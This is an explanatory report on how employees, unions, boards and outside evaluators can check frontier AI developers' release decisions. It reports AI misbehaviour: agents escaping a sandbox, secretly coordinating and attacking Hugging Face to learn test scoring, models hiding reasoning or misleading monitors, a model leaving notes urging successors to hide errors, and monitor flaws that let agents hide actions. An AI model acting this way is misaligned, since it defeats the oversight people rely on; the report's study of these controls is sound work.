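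Many of Jacob's colleagues already agreed with him. "Jacob took the group chat public," one wrote in an internal message. AI workers then pressed their executives to pause development. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and members of Congress called for investigations.

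Coxon's resignation drew a faster public response than any other objection by a single employee. The Hugging Face attack, METR's report on it and the July open letter had made such a response more likely, and Coxon said that METR's report had shaken him. A similar resignation a year earlier might have gone almost unnoticed. Coxon's departure did not by itself give anyone inside Anthropic more power to stop a model.

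David Robinson left OpenAI around the time of the three dismissals. He had spent three and a half years there, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. In a resignation essay quoted by Mowshowitz, he argued that new rules and laws would not be enough and that the companies needed a different culture. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. He wanted frontier developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

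This criticism carries particular weight because Robinson helped write the procedure through which OpenAI's safety staff advise on releases. He thought that the people running the process lacked experience that other industries take for granted, and an objection procedure does little about a danger that nobody at the company recognises. In the passages Mowshowitz quoted, Robinson did not say that anyone had blocked a report of his. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, publicly called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". It is unclear whether OpenAI has since hired the kind of engineers Robinson had in mind.

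### Warnings about unreleased models

In November 2026, Axios's sources said some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were too dangerous to release. They said that in tests some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's summary. They also said staff had found it difficult or even impossible to control the models in some tests. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

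An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither spokesperson appears to have denied the test results, and Anthropic's also conceded that a model can do damage while only employees use it.

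The sources were anonymous, and Axios did not report which models had misbehaved or how often. If the sources described the tests accurately, Korbak and Balesni had good reason to worry about losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning. Whether they broke company rules on handling information is a separate question.

### How much can so few cases show?

These employees are known because they lost their jobs or left publicly. Suppose staff at one developer raise 100 serious safety objections in a year. Managers act on 40 and reject 60, and one objector is later dismissed. The public would probably hear about the dismissal but not the 40 objections that succeeded. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which at least one news report attributed to researchers' concerns, may be a rare case in which the public did hear about a success, because OpenAI had already planned the release.

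The publicly known cases can also leave out failures. Some dismissed employees may stay silent to protect their careers, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements gave its departing employees a financial reason to do so. Wang claims that OpenAI had pushed out others in suspicious circumstances before her and her colleagues, but she gave no number. A developer could remove much of this guesswork by publishing the reporting figures that the AI Whistleblower Initiative asks for.

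The effect on colleagues is easier to judge than OpenAI's motive. An employee who hears that three respected researchers have gone, but not exactly what they did, can't tell whether her own conduct is safe. Even if OpenAI's reasons were excellent, she will probably avoid anything similar, including permitted conversations with evaluators. Korbak told the *Journal* that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but his account is plausible.

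Fear may also lead employees to take their objections to reporters instead of colleagues. The following month, more than two dozen people at or around the two companies spoke to Axios anonymously. If employees think that a signed argument to a colleague or an approved evaluator is riskier than an anonymous call to a reporter, managers will hear about problems later and in less technical detail. Press leaks, which OpenAI's investigation was meant to prevent, may then increase.

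OpenAI could reduce this fear without making anyone's personnel file public. It could publish the rules on outside contact that the three asked for, with examples of what is allowed on which apps. Its November agreements with outside evaluators set some limits, but the three consider them a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The board could also let Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two SSC members who are not on the board of OpenAI's business, read the investigators' evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it justified the dismissals.

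## Can staff bargain over safety together?

Employees can act as a group to press a developer over safety, but neither British nor American law requires the company to bargain with them over model releases. No frontier developer appears to recognise a union for the staff who build its models. Google DeepMind may become the first, because its London staff expect to vote soon on whether two unions should represent them.

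### The union bid at Google DeepMind

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. A week later the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. Recognition would make the CWU and a second union, Unite, the official negotiators for about 1,000 staff tied to the London office.

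Only CWU members took part in the vote to unionise at DeepMind, and 98% of those voting backed the bid, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Many people who read the headlines will have thought the whole office voted. The union does not appear to have published how many members it had there. If, for example, 150 of the 1,000 staff were members and all of them voted, 98% would be 147 people, or about 15% of the office.

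The organisers made four main demands, which Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* also listed:

- Google should stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI.
- It should restore its promise, which it dropped in February 2025, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.
- It should create an independent ethics oversight body.
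- Each employee should have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

These demands mostly concern how customers use the models, while safety frameworks mostly concern the models' capabilities. But a right to refuse work would also let a tester decline to work on a model she thought too dangerous, and an ethics body might hear her objection. The organisers wanted formal rights because informal appeals had failed. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one employee said management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each.

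Google rejected voluntary union recognition on 20 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported. DeepMind told staff by email that the talks could lead within months to a vote open to all eligible employees, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*.

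Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that on 1 December the vote was still to come and the group it covered had grown to 1,200 people. Her account relies largely on two anonymous organisers, who hope that more than half the office will take part.

Staff who seek union recognition could easily lose the vote. In November, staff at the British offices of the games company Rockstar voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). The union lost despite having hundreds of supporters there.

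Google also signed an agreement with another union, Prospect, in November (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). Prospect may now meet about 7,000 Google employees in Britain and invite them to join, but it cannot negotiate for them. The agreement does not cover DeepMind (UA.News, *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*).

### What recognition would give the staff

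A British union can obtain recognition against an employer's wishes through the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal. For applications since 30 October 2026, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* sets out roughly these steps:

1. The union asks the employer in writing. The employer has 10 working days to answer, and both sides get 20 more if it is willing to negotiate.
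2. If the talks fail, the union can apply to the CAC, provided at least 10% of the group it wants to represent are members. At DeepMind this would be 120 of 1,200.
3. The CAC normally recognises the union without a ballot if more than half of the group are members. Otherwise it holds a secret ballot, which the union wins with a majority of the votes cast. If it loses, it cannot apply again for the same group for three years.
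4. The two sides agree on a procedure for bargaining. If they can't, the CAC imposes one, which the courts can enforce.

It is unclear whether DeepMind's vote is part of this process or of a separate agreement with the unions.

Statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and anything else only if both sides agree. Even on these subjects, Google would have to negotiate but would not have to accept the unions' terms. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be out of scope. Steinhorn wrote that DeepMind now argues that staff cannot bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. This seems right about what the law can force on Google. In Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, the two unions sought bargaining only over "Pay,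 Hours & Holidays".

Google could voluntarily agree to more. A collective agreement can also cover discipline and the "allocation of work or duties", according to Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers. A right to refuse work fits under allocation of work much better than a say over releases. But most collective agreements in Britain are "binding in honour only", so a union whose employer breaks one usually has to threaten a strike rather than go to court. Individual employees may have a stronger legal claim, because some terms can become part of their employment contracts. A researcher could probably enforce a personal right to refuse a project this way, but would find it much harder to enforce a promise that Google will consult an ethics body before each launch.

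DeepMind's organisers have discussed a "research strike", in which staff would stop improving products such as Gemini. British law protects a union's call to strike only in a trade dispute, which must be mainly about matters such as working conditions, discipline or the allocation of work. In 1977 a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

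Parliament has since narrowed the definition, but his reasoning still suggests that the wording of a demand matters. A strike for the right to refuse military work would be easier to defend in court than a strike to make Google cancel a contract or withhold a model. If enough specialists used that right, Google might have to change its plans anyway.

DeepMind's staff are hard to replace, which gives them influence even without union recognition. Sofia Liguori, a researcher and union organiser, resigned in October 2026 over military work and published her employment agreement, which barred her from ever sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Steinhorn says the company is now looking to amend this clause in existing contracts. Liguori concluded that petitions were not enough and staff should have gone on strike, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

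### What American law protects

Most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, where the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not dismiss seven machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

The machinists were protesting their own working conditions. Employees who act only to protect the public are in a weaker position. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), nursing home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that the Act did not protect them because they had acted for the residents rather than for themselves. The Board's interpretations often change when its membership changes with each administration.

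Suppose five testers at OpenAI write to management that a model could help someone make a pathogen. If they mention only the danger to the public, the company could cite the nursing home case against them, although California's whistleblower law might protect them as individuals. If they also ask for more time to test, or for a promise that nobody will be dismissed over an unfavourable report, they are discussing their own working conditions. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had asked for clear rules on contact with outside safety organisations. Current employees who made that request together would have a good claim to protection, because they can be dismissed for breaking those rules.

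The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to do things such as hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. Professional staff can be supervisors. Under *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Act also excludes managerial employees, who help to set and carry out company policy. A researcher who merely advises on a model is probably covered. The head of a safety team and the company leaders on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group almost certainly aren't, so this law gives the least protection to the people whose objections executives are most likely to hear.

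If an American employer refuses to recognise a union, staff can ask the National Labor Relations Board to hold an election. Employees of the Wikimedia Foundation won theirs by 158 votes to 14, according to Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing*. If the union wins, the employer must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms of employment. Under *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the parties may discuss other lawful subjects if both want to, but neither can insist on it.

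The Supreme Court applied this limit in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), holding that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over its decision to stop serving a customer but did have to bargain over the effects on the workers it dismissed. Releasing a model is probably at least as far outside the duty to bargain. A union could still require the developer to bargain over a launch's effects on staff, such as overtime for the people who monitor the model.

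The table shows how four possible demands would probably fare. The right to refuse work is uncertain in the United States because it affects both employees' duties and the company's choice of products.

| Demand | Britain, after statutory recognition | United States, after a union wins an election |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for extra testing hours | Employer must negotiate | Employer must negotiate |
| No discipline for an unfavourable safety report | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Employer must negotiate |
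| Right to refuse a project on moral grounds | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Unsettled |
| Staff approval of releases | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Employer may refuse to discuss it |

### Open letters and the staff coalition

AI employees have so far relied mainly on petitions, which no company has a legal duty to answer. In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced in full. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of AI development once AI systems do much of it themselves. They wanted to be able to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The letter Jasmine Wang signed before OpenAI dismissed her was probably this one.

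OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to a count that Mowshowitz quoted, support on 28 July was as follows:

| Company | Signatories | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

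The shares probably understate support among researchers, since LinkedIn's totals include staff in sales and other departments. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees reportedly signed a petition that may be the same letter at a later date, because the letter was still gaining signatures. No published source appears to confirm that the two are the same.

Executives signed the letter too, so it is weak evidence of whether staff can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. It also required nothing of the companies at the time, since the request was to the government. Google's employees asked more of their company when they opposed the Pentagon deal, and Google kept the deal. Google had given up an earlier military AI contract, Project Maven, after thousands of employees petitioned against it in 2018 and several resigned. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had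 since weakened their bargaining power. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 worked because most of them threatened to leave at once.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is an attempt to organise more permanently. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times reported that the coalition aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage there.

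The coalition has no known right to information or to negotiate with any developer, and it is unclear how many people belong to it. It could still help members compare their companies' published promises with what happens at work, as long as they don't share confidential test results across companies.

### Employees on the board

A seat on the board would give employees a vote on the body that can overrule the chief executive. In the early 2020s an Alphabet shareholder proposed a much weaker measure, which would have required the board to include non-management employees in its first list of candidates for new directors, but would not have required the company to choose any of them. The proposal won 2.55% of the vote, according to PRI's *Non-Management Employee Representative Director at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Even if the founders cast 51% of all votes against it, only about 5% of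 the remaining votes supported it (2.55 of 49).

German law requires large companies to have employees' representatives on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. This system is called codetermination. Employees' representatives hold a third of the seats at most companies with more than 500 employees and half at those with more than 2,000, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

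The best causal evidence comes from a change in German law. Until August 1994, stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of board seats, even if they had fewer than 500 staff. Parliament then abolished this rule for small corporations founded after that date, but most older ones had to keep their employee directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after. To check that the difference was not just due to company age, it makes the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

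They found no effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers. Investment in buildings and equipment did not fall and may have risen. This is good evidence that employee directors do not raise their colleagues' pay at the expense of the company's future, at least where they hold a minority of seats.

The study by Jäger and colleagues is much weaker evidence about the release of a dangerous model. They did not measure harm to the public, and employees may care less about strangers' safety than about their own jobs. At Volkswagen, employ representatives held half the seats on the supervisory board but did not prevent the company from selling about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. One scandal can't show that employee directors make no difference.

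Unlike most German workers, staff at AI companies also have a financial interest in releases. Suppose an employee director at Anthropic owns 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million at the offer price of $83. If a delayed launch cut the share price by 10%, her shares would lose $166,000 in value. She would also have to please her voters, most of whom would own shares too and might not work on safety.

The best argument for an employee director is that she would know things other directors don't. An employee director at OpenAI who knew of Microsoft's unapproved Bing test, for example, could have raised it in the board meeting. Anthropic's trustees could try this without a new law by appointing a safety researcher to one of the board seats they control, perhaps from a list chosen by the safety staff. She would still work for the chief executive between board meetings, so the trustees would also need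 the company to promise that he could not fire her without their consent.

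## What say do outside evaluators and auditors have?

Outside evaluators can test a developer's models, question some of its staff and publish findings within agreed limits, but none can stop a release. Their influence depends on how much the developer lets them see, and on whether their findings reach someone who can act on them.

### The Hugging Face attack and its investigators

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

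OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly view the relevant infrastructure data.

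Even if all three had read for eight hours a day on all six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They gave much of the work to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators published their findings on 26 August and stated these limits. The report is therefore good evidence that the agents cooperated, but weaker evidence that the investigators found everything important in the records.

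In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions.

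OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what it had redacted. Two people with good access had evidently found serious faults within three weeks. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, so outsiders had to trust the company.

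### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would help verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment.

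Neither chief executive appears to have defined the access in detail. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, suggest a workable standard, under which an evaluator would see what a senior alignment researcher or an employee who does similar risk assessments can see. The developer would grant further requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would give the evaluator.

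They also recommend continuous assessment, because a developer's models and safeguards change quickly. Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. Neither he nor Altman appears to have promised that evaluators could hold a model back.

OpenAI then published its own expectations for outside assessors on 22 September, setting out four areas and seven principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). They include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay because attackers could use a published flaw. But if the problem is that a model behaves dangerously, a long delay could let the company launch the model before customers hear about the problem.

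### The four November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Length | Who sets the questions | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Apollo tests four agreed claims | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact |
| METR | Unclear | METR, within one training run | Unclear |
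| Transluce | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Agreed scope: the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Unclear | Agreed scope: monitoring, debugging and alignment during training | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Its researchers will look for "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. They will test whether training rewarded subversion, whether determined testers can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI had already reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

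The team will get relevant code and data, records of training runs, and the ability to query intermediate versions of models. If all six members work full-time, they will have about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigators. But their access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold something merely because it looks bad.

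METR has more freedom over its questions. It can choose what to investigate in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. That attack took place in an evaluation, so a similar one might well fall outside METR's present scope. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitors, if the two agree on the scope.

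Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the results. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is awkward for a firm that helps fix a model to also judge whether the fix worked.

### What assessors may repeat and publish

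Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It needs OpenAI to formally attest that the information is correct, or it must establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But to check the claim independently, Apollo would need that weekend's records, which may fall outside the agreed period.

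The rule has a sensible purpose, because staff can be mistaken and an assessor shouldn't publish gossip. But it also gives OpenAI some control over whether a true remark becomes public. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, so an employee who knows about the monitor may never meet the researcher who would want to hear about it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A reader might therefore learn that a monitor misses a certain kind of behaviour without being able to check the evidence. Apollo can tell readers how much the redactions matter.

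These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. In the summer monitoring test, evaluators could not disclose that OpenAI had redacted a particular passage.

Transluce has a more serious restriction. It will examine some unreleased models but cannot share results about internal-only ones with the public. In November, Axios' anonymous sources were worried about unreleased models in particular. Transluce might confirm their fears or show they were exaggerated, and the public might not learn of it either way.

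### Do the pilots keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz thinks they don't, although he welcomes the agreements and considers all four organisations good choices. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI restricts whom they may talk to. Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all after Altman's public commitment.

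OpenAI says it agrees a scope in advance because no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and because access has to be balanced with security and confidentiality. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said assessors would get "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for testing the company's key safety claims.

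The security concern is real, because an evaluator who worked at OpenAI in March could work at Anthropic in June and would remember what she saw. But a company can protect its secrets without much limiting what evaluators can ask. Charnock and colleagues list supervised work, limits on what leaves the building, background checks, and "cooling-off" periods before an evaluator may join a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. With these protections in place, confidentiality is a weaker reason to stop an assessor from interviewing an employee who isn't on a list.

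The lack of standards is a better reason to start small, at least the first time. It will be clearer whether this is a first step or a retreat in 2027, when Transluce's planned second engagement should bring broader access and Apollo's four months should be over.

The assessors' limited scope may matter more than their limited access. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although this was Amodei's main reason for wanting embedded evaluators. An assessor could find that a model is well aligned without asking whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the right reports or whether the chief executive rejected its recommendation. Transluce's second engagement may come closest to such a check, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform release decisions.

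### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In March 2026, Anthropic hosted the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The pilot was small, like OpenAI's summer exercise. Anthropic does not appear to have published terms for the ongoing arrangement Amodei promised, so nobody can yet compare them with OpenAI's.

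METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI's contribution to AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and said it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

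Outside trustees or directors would struggle to write this kind of technical rebuttal themselves, but Anthropic's policy now lets its trustees request reviews. There is no public sign that the May review delayed a model. A later METR assessment, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. NPR reported that the assessment prompted calls for new regulation, so its effect came through public debate.

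Google DeepMind does not appear to have promised embedded evaluators, but Google took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, on AI agents that might intentionally cause harm inside a company. The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which of their unpublished evidence METR disclosed in the public version, but they had no editorial control over METR's conclusions.

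Government evaluators can also run out of time or access. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied on its own testers instead, and the institute had no way to make the company wait for its results.

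### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

According to ITPro, OpenAI says its November agreements also support its commitments under the accord, which it says include independent assessments of its safety controls. If such agreements are enough to comply, a signatory can meet its commitments while choosing its own assessors and negotiating what they see.

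A bad finding by the auditor would not by itself stop a model. The board committee could act on it if the company gave the committee that power, as the OpenAI Foundation has. The accord may therefore make the most difference at Meta and xAI, where it is unclear whether the board has a safety committee, though a new committee that only receives an annual report would add little.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

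Illinois goes further than the accord by making an audit compulsory. Under SB 315, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. From 2028, it must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with these requirements.

This audit checks whether the company did what the law and its framework require, while evaluators such as Apollo and METR test whether the model is dangerous or the safeguards work. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and release a dangerous model, and a developer with a harmless model could fail over a missing document. But the Illinois auditor would be more useful than any of OpenAI's four assessors to an employee whose colleagues skipped a required test.

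The audit clause does not require a favourable result before a release. A negative audit could still give the state evidence of a violation and, like an employee's written objection, put the directors on notice. Because the audit is annual, the auditor may not learn of a skipped test until months after the launch.

California's legislature has considered two bills about auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers' handling of AI risks. A certified developer would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries its model caused. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer that failed could still have released its model, but without the defence. The bill's weakness was that certifiers might compete for developers' business by being lenient, which would make it harder for injured people to win their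 lawsuits.

AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This could have made auditors more trustworthy, but the bill would not have required developers to follow their findings or allowed auditors to block a model.

The European Union has a stronger arrangement because it combines outside evaluation with a regulator's power to restrict or withdraw a model. Its Code of Practice requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. The evaluators cannot halt anything, but an unfavorable evaluation might help persuade the regulator, the European Commission, to use its power.

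### Five tests of an outside check

Five questions help compare these arrangements: how much the outsider can see, who selects and pays her, whether she can publish a harsh conclusion, whether that conclusion reaches the board, and whether anyone has to act on it. A dash means the answer is unclear.

| Arrangement | Access | Selection and payment | Publication | Route to the board | Effect of a bad finding |
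|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site, no queries to the model involved | OpenAI admitted the team; METR took no payment | Public report | — | None required |
| OpenAI's November pilots | Agreed models, data and staff | OpenAI chose the four; METR takes no payment, the others — | Varies; OpenAI can redact Apollo's reports | — | No known power to stop a release |
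| METR's work on Anthropic | Part of the monitoring system; risk reports | METR takes no payment | METR has published criticism | Trustees can request reviews of risk reports | None required |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and unpublished evidence | Companies volunteered; METR took no payment | Companies control their evidence, not the conclusions | — | None required |
| White House accord | — | — | — | Each company promised a board committee | No legal effect |
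| Illinois audit | Must be enough to judge compliance | Developer retains the auditor | — | — | Possible evidence of a violation |
| California's SB 813 (2025 text) | — | State approves the certifiers; certification is voluntary | — | — | Loss of a legal defence |

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It therefore has no fee to lose, but it can't do this work if developers stop giving it access. Illinois, by contrast, will require developers to retain an auditor every year, but a developer can presumably replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, much as companies can with their financial auditors.

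The easiest thing to improve is how evaluators' findings reach the people who make decisions. When OpenAI was preparing to release the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025, METR (2025) reviewed the company's tests and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The November protocols contain a section on oversight and dispute resolution, but it is unclear whether an assessor can take a dispute to the board. Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious or unresolved findings go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust, and eventually to a government agency if the company's governance fails. They also recommend that the developer publish a plan for dealing with each report.

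In other industries, an outsider's judgement has direct consequences. US government inspectors work in slaughterhouses, and a plant generally can't sell its meat without their mark of inspection. An AI developer would resist giving METR similar authority, with some justification, because nobody has agreed how safe a model must be and METR isn't accountable to voters. Sending findings directly to OpenAI's board committee would avoid that difficulty, because the committee already has the power to halt the next release. If Apollo discovered in its tenth week that OpenAI's monitors missed a common form of subversion, it would need only the right to tell the committee.
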